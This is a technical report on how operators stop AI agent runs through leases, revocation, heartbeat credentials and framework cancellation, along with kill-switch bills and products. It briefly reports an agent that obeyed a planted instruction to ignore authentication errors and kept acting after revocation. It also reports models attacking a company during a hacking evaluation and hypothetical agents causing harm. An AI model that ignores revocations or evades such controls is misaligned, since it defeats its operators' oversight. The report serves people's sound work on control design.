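# Stopping AI agent runs: leases, revocation and termination when policies change, users withdraw access, alarms fire or budgets run out

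## What must stop when an agent run is stopped

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary programs carry them out. The software sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, such as a request to read a file, query a database or send a message. A program executes the call and sends the result back to the model, which chooses the next step. This loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or something else ends it. An agent run is one execution of this loop, together with everything it starts.

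Operators sometimes have to end a run early because a company changes its rules, a user withdraws access, a monitoring system raises an alarm, or the budget runs out. Ending an ordinary program's process (the running instance that the operating system tracks) usually stops it. An agent run is harder to end because much of it lives outside any one process. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that the agent may already have handed tasks to other agents, set a timer for later, or started a program that can keep running without it.

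### The parts of a run

Suppose a user lets an agent migrate a company's billing records from an old system to a new one. The orchestrator, the software that starts, schedules, tracks and stops runs, launches the agent and gives it an access token, which is a string of characters that the billing system accepts as proof of permission. This token is valid for one hour. The agent starts three sub-agents, which are further model loops, and gives each a share of the records. It also queues 500 e-mails to customers for a separate worker program to send. Together, the agent and its sub-agents make two tool calls a second. Each call that writes to the new billing system has an effect, meaning a change outside the run. Some companies route such calls through a gateway, a component that allows or denies each one, while others send them straight to the billing system.

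Ten minutes into the run, somebody wants all of it to stop. The run has made 1,200 calls and sent some of the e-mails, and the token is valid for another fifty minutes.

Stopping a run can require finding many kinds of objects. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use "carrier" for any object that can preserve, pass on or exercise a run's authority. Their examples include child processes, delegated credentials, queue records, timers, webhooks (addresses that another service calls when an event occurs) and records of failed calls awaiting a retry. Lu adds saved state, because instructions in shared memory or a changed configuration file can influence other agents after the run that wrote them has ended.

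Stopping things in the wrong order can start new work. In Lu's example, a program waits for a regular signal from the agent and begins a task if the signal fails to arrive. Stopping the agent would therefore start the task, so the operator has to disable the task before stopping the agent. If some service must keep running, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops.

### Process, permission, effects

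Stopping a run can mean ending its process, its permission or its effects. In the billing run, each of these can happen without the others.

- The orchestrator kills the main process. The token is still good for fifty minutes, so a sub-agent on another machine with a copy of it goes on writing records. The mail worker receives no signal at all and keeps sending.
- The company revokes the token and leaves the process alone. Every write to the billing system now fails. The model receives the error messages and may try other routes, and each attempt costs money in model calls. If the mail worker has its own credentials, the e-mails still go out.
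- The gateway refuses every call and the mail service freezes the queue. No record changes and no customer hears anything, yet the process is alive and the token valid. If someone lifts the block by mistake, the run carries on from where it was.

A run can still have effects after the controller has received a successful reply to its cancellation request, revoked the token and seen the local process exit. In a case constructed by Zhu and Wang, the run has put a message in a durable queue before the stop and placed a hold with an outside provider, much as a travel agent holds a seat before paying for it. After the controller has taken its three steps, a remote worker takes the message from the queue and turns the hold into a finished transaction. The controller's observations were all accurate, but none of them covered the queue. Killing the remote worker would be a poor fix because it may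 also be doing legitimate work for somebody else.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which covers the design of harnesses, the programs that run the loop around a model, reports a smaller failure of the same kind. In one test, a person pressed Ctrl-C during a command that took 30 seconds. The harness immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect. About 30 seconds later, the process exited with the code that means success. This happened in all three tries. The false report matters as much as the late side effect, because a person or model told that the command was aborted may well run it again.

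Some protocols that agents use do not guarantee that a request to cancel running work will stop it. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls built into agent frameworks and protocols, with separate entries for stopping a run and for effects already under way. A2A, a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to one another, lets an operator cancel one task at a time, "but success is not guaranteed". *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested several frameworks and found that work can keep running after a cancellation or timeout.

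In some systems, ending the agent's process also ends a permission. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for contracts that govern AI agents, NVIDIA's OpenShell runtime issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones whenever an operator restarts a sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent runs). The restart does not recall an e-mail that a mail service has already accepted.

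### Four triggers

A policy change, a user's revocation, an anomaly alarm or an exhausted budget can each end the billing run, but whoever ends it must meet different requirements in each case.

| Trigger | In the billing run | Who decides | How certain the reason is | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy change | The company forbids agents to write to billing records | Whoever owns the policy | The rule is certain; its reach over work already begun may not be | Often set by a date, sometimes immediate |
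| User revocation | The user withdraws the agent's access | The user alone | Complete: the withdrawal is itself the reason | Immediate, since each further action lacks consent |
| Anomaly threshold | A detector's score for the run crosses a limit | Software, or security staff on its advice | A matter of probability; the alarm may be false | Highest if the alarm is right |
| Budget exhaustion | Spending reaches the cap | Whoever set the cap, in advance | Arithmetic, if the cost figures are up to date | Foreseeable; overshoot costs money |

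Of the reasons to stop a run, an anomaly alarm is the hardest to handle, because it is the most urgent and has the weakest evidence behind it. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular, interviewed for IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, suggests watching for sudden spikes in call rates, large or unusual data pulls and repeated permission denials. The example run, a billing migration, pulls a large amount of data by design, so it would look suspicious even when working correctly. Stopping it on a false alarm would leave the company with half its records in each system. An alarm can also miss a real problem. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people can interrupt AI agents, includes a scenario in which an agent drifts off course so gradually that no single step warrants a stop.

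A user's revocation needs no such weighing. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that at common law, a person who grants an agent authority ends the relationship by revoking that authority. Under the contracts it proposes, revocation would also invalidate every credential derived from the original grant, including those of sub-agents, and would not depend on the agent's cooperation. It is harder to decide who counts as the user. In one scenario in *The Law of Stop*, an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the house is a child with no account. Similarly, in the billing run, the employee who granted access is on holiday, and a colleague who never had any rights over the agent is watching wrong e-mails go out. For AI inside purchased business software, IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to stop it.

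Budget exhaustion is the only one of these triggers that the orchestrator can predict. If it can estimate the cost of the next call, it can refuse that call before the money runs out. Policy changes, unlike anomalies, can be scheduled, and the people making them can choose whether to let runs finish first.

### The stop window

How much a run can still do depends on how long the stop takes. The stop window is the time until no further effect of the run can occur, and it has four parts:

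$$W = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{cut}} + t_{\text{finish}}$$

Detection lasts from the event that calls for a stop until somebody, or some program, notices it. Decision lasts until a person or a rule orders the stop. The cut lasts until every place that accepts the run's actions has begun to refuse them. Each such place starts refusing when news of the revocation arrives or when the permission expires by itself, whichever is earlier, and the slowest place sets the total. If news takes $d_i$ to reach place $i$ and the permission there has $x_i$ left to run, then

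$$t_{\text{cut}} = \max_i \, \min(d_i, x_i).$$

The remaining work is already past its commit point, the last moment at which the system could have withheld the effect, and has to run to completion.

Suppose the billing agent starts writing wrong amounts. A detector takes 20 seconds to raise the alarm, the engineer on call takes three minutes to decide, the revocation reaches the gateway 5 seconds later, and calls already committed take another 30 seconds to finish. The window is 235 seconds. The run makes 410 calls before the gateway starts refusing them, 360 of them during the engineer's three minutes, so a faster revocation message would prevent few of them.

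If the message gets lost and the token has fifty minutes left when the engineer decides to stop the run, the agent can make up to 6,000 more calls. With a one-minute lease, a permission that lapses unless its issuer renews it, the agent could make at most 120. Sherlock recommends time-bound credentials for much the same reason, so that "the agents don't operate in perpetuity".

A stop window is hard to interpret without its starting point. If it starts at the decision to stop, as it would in an orchestrator's own log, it includes only the last two terms. This suits a user's revocation, where there is nothing to detect and the decision has already been made. For an anomaly, most of the damage can occur before the window starts. *The Law of Stop* also describes such a case, in which an agent liquidates an investment portfolio before its owner can react.

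The end of the window is also hard to establish. Lu wants a verifier, independent of the software that performed the shutdown, to check for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts: the old authority can cause no further effects, it still can, or the evidence is inconclusive. A timeout never changes an inconclusive verdict to "no further effects", which seems right because getting no response from a mail worker is only weak evidence that its queue is empty.

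Stopping a run does not reverse what it has already done. Lu notes that a shutdown may not undo a change to another organisation's system, and customers cannot unread an e-mail. Halting can also cause harm. In another scenario from *The Law of Stop*, an agent has diverted power from a country's desalination plants, and the plants still need days to recover after the halt. The EU's AI Act accordingly requires that people be able to bring a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state.

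### Kill switches in Congress and on the market

The subject drew wider public attention in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills, according to Semafor. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference (the running of a model), cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut a system down. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would also consider milder steps, such as slowing a system or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup.

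The bill would apply to few companies. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. After a serious incident, the department could order a shutdown, and a company that defied the order would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Incidents in structured testing do not count, so the bill probably would not cover the incident that prompted it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress takes over in January.

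This is too coarse a way to stop a single agent run. If the model's provider stopped inference, the billing agent and its three sub-agents could not choose any further actions, but the token would remain valid and the mail worker would keep working through its queue. None of the capabilities the bill requires deals with either problem.

Senator John Kennedy tried on 16 September to fast-track the AI Emergency Button Act, under which AI companies rather than the government would press the button. Rand Paul blocked it by objecting, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He warned that an open-ended mandate could affect everything from search engines to medical software. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House proposal announced that month, comes closer to controlling individual runs. It would have the National Institute of Standards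 and Technology develop ways to discover, track and control agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Security companies moved faster. In September a representative of CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, told SiliconANGLE that it had no kill switch for a rogue agent, at least not in the form customers might expect. On 3 November it announced one. CrowdStrike says an authorised administrator can terminate an agent, prevent it from launching again on a chosen machine or group of machines, and cut off its access to the company network. It also says the product logs every action. The announcement describes termination "at its root, where it runs", but at launch the stop worked only at the gateway. Termination on the endpoint, the machine where the agent runs, was to come "soon".

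In a companion release of the same day, CrowdStrike argued that tools that only monitor network traffic cannot stop an action, because the agent executes on the endpoint, and that they cannot detect an agent whose model runs locally. The argument seems to apply to a stop at the gateway too, until the endpoint part is available. The company also does not mention queued jobs, or tokens that an agent has already passed to a service elsewhere.

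Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga raised a different objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did. Within the stop window, a better switch shortens the cut but not detection or decision. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists competing products that go further in some respects. Straiker's can revoke an agent's access to particular tools and data, and Trust3 AI's can trigger without a person when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold. An automatic trigger removes the engineer's three minutes from the window, but makes the stop depend on the score being reliable.

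## How a lease grants, renews and ends authority

A stop order works only if it arrives. A lease avoids this problem because its issuer can stop the holder by not renewing it.

The idea of a lease comes from file servers. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, considered workstations that keep copies of shared files in their own memory. A workstation can read its copy without contacting the server each time, but the copy goes out of date when somebody else changes the file. The server therefore issues a lease with each copy. For a fixed term, say ten seconds, the server lets nobody change the file without the leaseholder's approval, so the workstation can safely read its copy. After that, the workstation has to request an extension, and it receives the new version if the file has changed.

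When somebody wants to write to the file, the server asks every leaseholder for approval. A workstation that doesn't answer may have crashed, or it may be cut off from the network and still reading its copy. The server can't tell which, but in either case the lease expires at the end of its term and the write can go ahead, so an unreachable workstation delays a write by at most one term.

An orchestrator can use the same reasoning to decide when to treat a lost agent as stopped. If it loses contact with a billing sub-agent that holds a one-minute lease, it waits a minute, plus an allowance for clock error, and then gives the records to another agent. Gray and Cheriton, however, assumed that a workstation would stop using its copy when the lease ended, and they excluded machines that break the protocol. An agent that follows instructions planted in a web page may break any protocol, so the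 gateway or the billing system has to check the expiry itself.

### Choosing the term

Short terms cost messages. In Gray and Cheriton's model, $N$ workstations each read a file $R$ times a second, and the server handles

$$\frac{2NR}{1 + R\,t_c}$$

messages a second to extend leases, where $t_c$ is the term as the workstation experiences it. Each extension takes a request and a reply. It covers the read that prompted it and, on average, $R\,t_c$ further reads. They measured 0.864 reads a second, so a ten-second term divides this traffic by about 9.6. That left total server traffic only 4.5% above what it would be if leases never expired, and longer terms could save very little more. For slower networks they thought terms of 10 to 30 seconds would still do.

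The evidence for this is limited. According to a later review of *Leases*, the trace came from one workstation recompiling a program, so Gray and Cheriton had to simulate any competition for files. The general pattern should still hold for agents, because one renewal covers every call made during the term.

For the billing run, with its two calls a second, suppose that the agent and its three sub-agents each renew halfway through their term.

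| Lease term | Renewals per hour | Issuer outage the run is sure to survive | Most calls after the last renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2,880 | 5 seconds | 20 |
| 1 minute | 480 | 30 seconds | 120 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 5 minutes | 1,200 |
| 1 hour | 8 | 30 minutes | 7,200 |

Renewal traffic hardly matters here, since 480 renewals an hour are few beside 7,200 tool calls. The difficult trade-off is between the last two columns, because a lease long enough to keep the run going through an outage also keeps it going when a revocation never reaches it.

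Load can also affect the choice of lease length. Google's Chubby, a service that programs use to agree on which of them is in charge, keeps clients' sessions alive with leases. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) gives the default extension as 12 seconds, but an overloaded server may grant longer extensions to reduce the number of renewals. An orchestrator that did the same would have its longest stop windows when it was busiest. Chubby's handling of renewal requests is more useful for stopping agents. The server holds each request until the old lease has almost run out, but can reply early if it has other information to send. An orchestrator could send a revocation in the same way.

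### Clock errors and late writes

The issuer and the holder measure the term on different clocks, and the lease also loses some time on its way to the holder. Gray and Cheriton therefore have the holder count on less than the issuer granted:

$$t_c = \max\bigl(0,\; t_s - (m_{\text{prop}} + 2m_{\text{proc}}) - \varepsilon\bigr)$$

Here $t_s$ is the term at the server, $m_{\text{prop}}$ the travel time of a message, $m_{\text{proc}}$ the time to process it at each end, and $\varepsilon$ the allowance for clock error. If a ten-second lease takes 0.1 seconds to arrive and the clocks may differ by 0.2 seconds, the holder can rely on it for 9.7 seconds.

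Clock errors are dangerous when the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, because the server may then allow a write while the workstation is still using its copy. The opposite errors only cause early renewals. The clocks can show different times as long as they run at nearly the same speed, because the server can send the lease term as a duration. When a gateway checks an agent's lease, a slow gateway clock prolongs the agent's authority.

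Clocks can also jump. In a critique of a locking method for the Redis database, Kleppmann (2016) noted that Redis timed expiry with a system clock that could move by minutes at once, for example when an administrator corrected it.

Even with perfect clocks, a lease holder that pauses can write after its lease expires. In Kleppmann's example, a program obtains a lease and then freezes while its runtime cleans up memory, which can occasionally take minutes. The lease expires and another program takes over. The first program then resumes and writes without detecting the expiry. Checking the expiry just before writing doesn't solve this, because the program can pause between the check and the write. Network delays can also make a write arrive late, even if the program never pauses. In an incident at GitHub, the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. Agents routinely pause while waiting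 for the model, so a lease that was valid when the harness called the model may have expired by the time the harness sends the tool call.

Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that rises each time the lock service grants a lease. The holder sends it with every write. If the first program has token 33 and its successor has 34, the storage service refuses a late write with 33 once it has processed a write with 34. This doesn't depend on clocks or on the first program stopping when its lease expires, but the storage service has to check the tokens.

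Chubby had a similar mechanism ten years earlier. Burrows describes adding one number to each write request and one if-statement to the file server to check it. For services that couldn't check the number, Chubby could wait up to a minute before letting another client take a lost holder's lock, in the hope that any late requests would have arrived by then. A minute would have been too short for GitHub's 90-second delay.

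Kleppmann's storage service refuses token 33 because it has already received token 34, but a stopped run often has no successor. If nobody takes over the billing records, the billing system never receives 34 and accepts the stopped run's late write. The orchestrator therefore has to tell the billing system to refuse any token below 34. The number then serves as an epoch, a counter that the orchestrator raises at each revocation, and the rule for refusing older numbers is a fence. The message that sets the fence can get lost, so the billing system should also check the lease's expiry when each request arrives.

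### What an agent's lease contains

A file lease covers one file. An agent's lease has to describe a piece of work. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, define it by a goal, a phase of the task, a set of resources, a set of permitted types of effect, and a number of actions. They mention that a deadline can accompany the number of actions. A billing sub-agent's lease might read:

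- Goal and phase: migrate the billing records; copying stage.
- Resources: the new system's records for customers whose names begin with A to F.
- Permitted effects: create and update records. Deleting records and sending e-mail are not on the list.
- Number of actions: 40.
- Expiry: one minute after issue.

The phase is there because the same agent with the same tools may need different permissions at different stages. Zhang and Zhang's example is a coding agent that moves from testing code to publishing it, at which point its actions affect other people.

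A cap on the number of actions limits damage without relying on a clock. A billing sub-agent makes about 30 calls a minute, so a cap of 40 leaves it room to work. If it gets stuck in a loop and makes ten calls a second, the lease runs out after four seconds. A gateway can check resources, effects and counts mechanically. The goal is harder to check, because somebody or something has to judge whether a call serves it, and a cautious judge will refuse some legitimate calls.

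Under Zhang and Zhang's scheme, the user also sets a ceiling on the agent's authority at the start. The agent can give up authority at any time and can regain it below the ceiling by meeting conditions set in advance, such as passing a test. Nothing that happens during the run can raise the ceiling, because an agent may be able to manufacture evidence of its own reliability. The scheme is a formal model without measurements, so it doesn't show how often such leases would interrupt useful work.

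Leases form an order. With goal $g$, phase $p$, resources $R$, effect types $E$ and number of actions $\tau$, a lease $L'$ is no greater than $L$ when

$$g' \sqsubseteq g,\quad p' \sqsubseteq p,\quad R' \subseteq R,\quad E' \subseteq E,\quad \tau' \le \tau,$$

where $g' \sqsubseteq g$ means that $g'$ is the same goal or a part of it, and likewise for phases. A sub-agent's lease must be no greater than its parent's. Otherwise an agent could obtain a permission it lacks by starting a sub-agent that has it. Zhang and Zhang add that the right to start a sub-agent is no right to hand over everything the parent holds, so in practice the child's lease should be narrower.

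A child agent's lease should also end no later than its parent's. If the parent has a one-minute lease and the child a one-hour lease, the child can keep working for up to an hour after the parent's lease lapses. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) prevents this by limiting an agent to permissions that every member of its delegation chain holds and that have not expired. A later expiry date on the child's credential then has no effect. But the gateway needs the whole chain to apply this rule. A service that receives only the child's credential relies on that credential's expiry date, so the issuer must set the date correctly when issuing it.

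Narrowing each child's lease separately doesn't limit what the children can spend together. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. If each inherits the full limit, they can spend 200 between them. The order above misses this because it compares one child with one parent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two others, each of which buys one. The system has to check the remaining quantity and reserve part of it in one indivisible step, so that two agents can't both reserve the last item. In the billing run, three leases of 40 actions each should therefore come out of an allowance of at least 120.

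### Heartbeats that keep a whole tree of agents alive

Renewing every sub-agent's lease separately becomes laborious when there are hundreds. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) instead lets one regular message from a parent agent, its heartbeat, keep all its children's permissions valid. When a parent creates a child agent, it derives the child's secret key from its own keys. It also issues a credential containing a hash, a kind of fingerprint, that ties the child to the parent's heartbeat key. From then on, the scheme works in three steps.

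1. The parent divides time into slots of length $\Delta h$, say ten seconds. In each slot it signs a message containing the slot's number and sends the signature to its children. This is the heartbeat.
2. When a child wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with the slot number and the parent's signature, and returns the result with its credential. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old proof.
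3. The service works out the current slot from its own clock and refuses the child if the heartbeat is too old. It then checks the parent's signature, the fingerprint and the child's signature.

For the third step, the service needs a clock and the parent's public key, which it stored earlier, so it doesn't have to contact anyone. To stop all the children, an operator stops the parent, which ends the heartbeats.

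If $W_{\max}$ is the greatest age at which a service accepts a heartbeat and $\varepsilon$ is the clock error between parent and service, the children can keep acting for at most

$$W \le W_{\max} + \Delta h + \varepsilon.$$

The extra $\Delta h$ arises because the service counts in whole slots. With a 10-second heartbeat and a 30-second freshness window, it accepts heartbeats from the current slot and the three before it. If the parent signs at the start of a slot and then stops, its signature remains valid for 40 seconds. One second of clock error makes that 41. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. A service whose clock was 30 seconds slow accepted heartbeats for 70 seconds, while a fast clock shortened the time. The bound covers only the time to cut off authority, and Deochake notes that the time to notice the problem is additional.

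Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, the standard by which many web services issue access tokens. That figure comes from dividing a one-hour token's 3,600-second lifetime by 40 seconds, so it depends on the settings chosen for both. The gain over a five-minute credential would be 7.5-fold. In the billing run, 40 seconds allows at most 80 further calls, compared with 7,200 on a fresh one-hour token. An ordinary one-minute lease would allow 120, so most of the gain comes from the short lifetime. The heartbeat adds efficiency, since the parent signs one message per slot however many children it has. For 1,000 sub-agents, the traffic is about 16 kilobytes a second.

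In one test, Deochake killed an orchestrator while its five workers were making tool calls. With OAuth tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds measured, and their tokens had almost an hour left. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. At the rate of about four calls a second seen in both cases, the OAuth workers could have made some 14,000 calls before their tokens expired.

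A larger test used 49 agents on four levels: a root, 3 coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake killed the root, all 48 others lost access within 16.0 seconds, under the bound of 20 seconds. Agents on the lowest level kept access no longer than the others. In a smaller test with three levels, a grandchild agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the bound of 8. The excess may be only measurement delay.

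The scheme works even if the model doesn't comply with a revocation. Deochake planted an instruction telling a worker to ignore authentication errors and continue, and the worker followed it. The worker made 20 calls after the revocation when only guardrails (safety checks inside the agent's own software) were in place, but with heartbeats all ten of its attempts failed.

Someone who steals a child's key can act only while the real parent's heartbeats continue. In Deochake's test, the thief lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent's revocation. But a thief with the parent's heartbeat key can sign new heartbeats indefinitely, even after the operator has shut the parent down. Somebody then has to tell every service to stop accepting that key, which takes the kind of network message that the scheme otherwise avoids. Deochake's defence is to keep the key in hardware that nobody can extract it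 from.

Stopping a single child looks less reliable than stopping all of them. To stop one child, the parent is supposed to leave it out when sending heartbeats. But the heartbeat doesn't name a child, so under the published algorithms an excluded child could use one that a sibling passes on. Deochake proposes passing heartbeats from agent to agent as one of the delivery methods.

### Longer leases for safer actions

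Deochake's freshness window is the same for a child that reads a record and a child that deletes one. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose shorter leases for more powerful actions. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and borrows others when it needs them. The longest lease for a permission $x$ is

$$\ell_{\max}(x) = \frac{L}{w(x)},$$

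where $w(x)$ is a weight for the power of the action and $L$ is a constant. With $L$ at 60 minutes, an agent may hold a read permission (weight 1) for 60 minutes and a write permission (weight 3) for 20. Changing settings or access rights has weight 9, which gives 6 minutes and 40 seconds.

These terms are much longer than Deochake's 40 seconds. In the billing run, a 20-minute write lease would allow 2,400 calls if no revocation arrived. But Parkinson and colleagues also let the issuer revoke a permission early, and the agent can return one it no longer needs. Each permission uses up units of the agent's budget for as long as the agent holds it, and the agent can see how many. When the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws all the permissions the agent has borrowed. Sub-agents draw on their parent's budget, so starting more of them doesn't increase the total.

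In a worked example from Parkinson and colleagues, a coding agent repairs a failing build and returns its write permission after six minutes. In a second case, an injected instruction makes an agent collect read access to eight private repositories. The budget runs out, which ends all eight leases 42 to 49 minutes before their terms expire. Both cases come from a simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea. Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether real models would return permissions early.

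The weights also measure power to change things, so they miss the risk of an agent reading private data. A separate rule therefore forbids dangerous combinations, such as access to private data together with a channel to the outside. Parkinson and colleagues concede that a disclosure can take seconds. For irreversible actions, they recommend a ban or a separate approval for each use, which seems a better safeguard than any lease term.

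### When a network fault looks like a revocation

The main objection to leases is that they can stop good work. A service stops receiving fresh heartbeats both when an operator stops the parent and when a cable fails, and it can't distinguish the two. With Deochake's recommended settings, a legitimate group of agents loses access after 40 seconds of failed heartbeat delivery, which he calls unacceptable for mission-critical work. He still prefers this to letting agents keep their access whenever the network is down, because a rogue agent can do irreversible harm.

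The simplest reply is to tolerate more missed heartbeats. Deochake simulated 100 children in a network that lost 10% of heartbeats. Services wrongly refused 1.11% of attempts with a 10-second freshness window and 0.15% with a 30-second window. The longer window adds 20 seconds to the stop time, or 40 calls in the billing run. Much of the remaining 0.15% seems to come from the start of the simulation, when a child that misses its first heartbeat has no earlier one to use. After that, a child has to miss four in a row before it is wrongly refused, which at 10% loss should happen about once in 10,000 slots. Sending the first heartbeat with the credential would probably remove most of the false refusals.

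A grace period of $g$ slots adds $g\,\Delta h$ to the bound, so it has the same effect as a longer freshness window. A two-slot grace period would raise the limit from 40 to 60 seconds and from 80 to 120 calls.

The parent can also sign heartbeats in advance and hand them out. In the simulation, handing out three slots' worth reduced false refusals from 0.15% to 0.01%. Deochake says this doesn't weaken safety, because services can drop the parent's key if revocation is needed. But that again requires a message, and if it fails to arrive, the children can use the three extra heartbeats to keep acting for up to 70 seconds.

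Sending each heartbeat over two separate paths achieved the same 0.01% without adding to the stop time. This requires a second channel, and the benefit depends on the two channels failing independently. An outage that takes down a whole data centre may well cut both. The other remedies don't help much against a long fault either. To keep working through five minutes without contact, the billing run would need permissions that last five minutes, and it could then make 600 calls after a lost revocation.

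An orchestrator could save an agent's work without extending its permission by adapting the way Chubby handles late renewals. When a client can't renew its lease in time, Burrows explains, Chubby's software on the client's machine blocks the application's calls to the service, warns the application that its session is in jeopardy, and waits another 45 seconds by default. If contact returns, the application carries on where it was; otherwise, the session ends. For an agent, the gateway would refuse calls as soon as the lease expired, but the orchestrator would keep the process, the conversation and the list of unfinished records until a second deadline. With a five-minute deadline, a two-minute fault would delay the migration without destroying it. The orchestrator would also have to pause the model so that it doesn't spend those two minutes making calls that the gateway refuses.

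## Cancelling, pausing and timing out a run in agent frameworks

When an agent's lease runs out, the gateway refuses its calls, but the agent's code keeps running. To stop the code, operators use the controls in agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build and run agents. A framework may let an operator cancel a run, pause it until a person approves an action, or give it a time limit. Each of these can leave work running, because a framework can stop only code that can receive the request to stop.

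### How a stop request reaches running code

Most cancellation is cooperative, meaning that the running code has to respond to the request by ending itself. In asyncio, Python's standard library for running many tasks on one thread, a function gives up control whenever it waits for something, such as a reply from the billing system. If the orchestrator has cancelled the task, Python raises an error there, which ends the function unless it catches the error and continues.

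Many tools are ordinary blocking functions, which don't give up control while they wait. Frameworks run them on worker threads so that the rest of the agent can continue, but Python has no safe way to stop a thread from outside. If the orchestrator cancels a task that is waiting for a worker thread, the task stops waiting and the orchestrator receives a cancellation error, but the thread keeps running and can still complete an action such as writing a billing record.

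JavaScript has a similar problem even without threads. Its asynchronous code returns a promise, an object representing a future result, and outside code can't interrupt the work that produces that result. A program can pass a function an AbortSignal, an object that signals cancellation, but the function has to act on it. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, makes cancellation optional for a related reason. A single-threaded program that does one thing at a time can do little about a cancellation message that arrives while it is busy.

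An orchestrator that can't rely on a run to stop itself can end the process. On Linux and macOS, it usually sends SIGTERM first, a signal that the program can ignore or catch in order to clean up. If it sends SIGKILL, the operating system ends the process and all its threads, including any worker thread that cancellation couldn't stop, without running any more of the program's code. A framework that runs each blocking tool in its own process can therefore kill one tool without losing the rest of the run.

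### Cancellation in MCP and A2A

Many tools run on somebody else's server, so the orchestrator can't kill a call directly and can only request its cancellation. Agents often reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. Under the July 2026 rules in the protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a server that receives a cancellation should stop the work and send no response, but it may ignore the message if it can't cancel the request. The client gets no acknowledgement and should disregard any response that arrives later, so it can't determine whether the call stopped or ran to the end. The same is true after a timeout, when the client sends the same cancellation and stops waiting.

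Over HTTP, the client cancels by closing the response stream, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. A network fault can therefore cancel work the client still wants, much as several missed heartbeats can.

For longer jobs, the server can answer a tool call with a task if the client supports tasks. A task is a record with an ID that the client uses to check progress. It survives a lost connection, so killing the agent's process doesn't cancel it. To cancel it, the orchestrator has to send a separate request with the task's ID. Since the server alone decides which calls become tasks, the orchestrator should be ready to save an ID after any call.

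The effect of that request has changed. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025), an experimental part of the November 2025 version, a server had to mark the task as cancelled before replying, and the mark stayed even if the work then ran to completion. A client could therefore still see "cancelled" after a payment had gone through. Tasks have since moved out of the core protocol into an extension. The extension's version of the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge a cancellation but not to stop the work, and the task may end as "completed". This obligation is weaker, but it allows the final status to be accurate. A client may delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, but an orchestrator would do better to keep the record and check until the task reaches a final state.

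A2A's rules for cancelling tasks passed between agents are about as weak. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the server attempts the cancellation and returns the task's updated state, or an error if the task can't be cancelled in its current state. One cause of this error is that the task has already finished, so the orchestrator has to fetch the task's state to find out what happened. It can't see more than that state, because A2A lets agents work together without revealing their tools or internal state. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, part of the documentation for a framework that supports A2A, states that a "canceled" status acknowledges the intention to cancel but doesn't prove that an active worker has stopped.

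### Khan's test of six frameworks

The protocols at least state how little they guarantee. Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, examined the frameworks' own controls in *Stop Means Stop*, published in July 2026. The paper sets four conditions that an operator would expect a stop to meet:

- Approval: while the run waits for a person's decision, none of the effects under the operator's control occurs.
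- Rejection: an effect that the person rejects never occurs.
- Resumption: each effect occurs at most once, however often the run pauses and resumes.
- Cancellation and timeout: once the caller has learned of the stop, the run has no further effects.

For each possible failure, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could show it. Plain functions replaced the agent's decisions, so the result didn't depend on a language model's choices. A function that stood for an effect added a line to a log at its commit point. Before each test, Khan defined what would count as a failure, such as a log line that appears during a pause. Every verdict was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

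In the table, "fails" means that the unwanted effect occurred. A dash means that the test didn't apply or that Khan didn't run it.

| Test | LangGraph | LlamaIndex Workflows | Microsoft Agent Framework | OpenAI Agents SDK | CrewAI | LangGraph.js |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel action during an approval pause | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | No approval gate | Fails |
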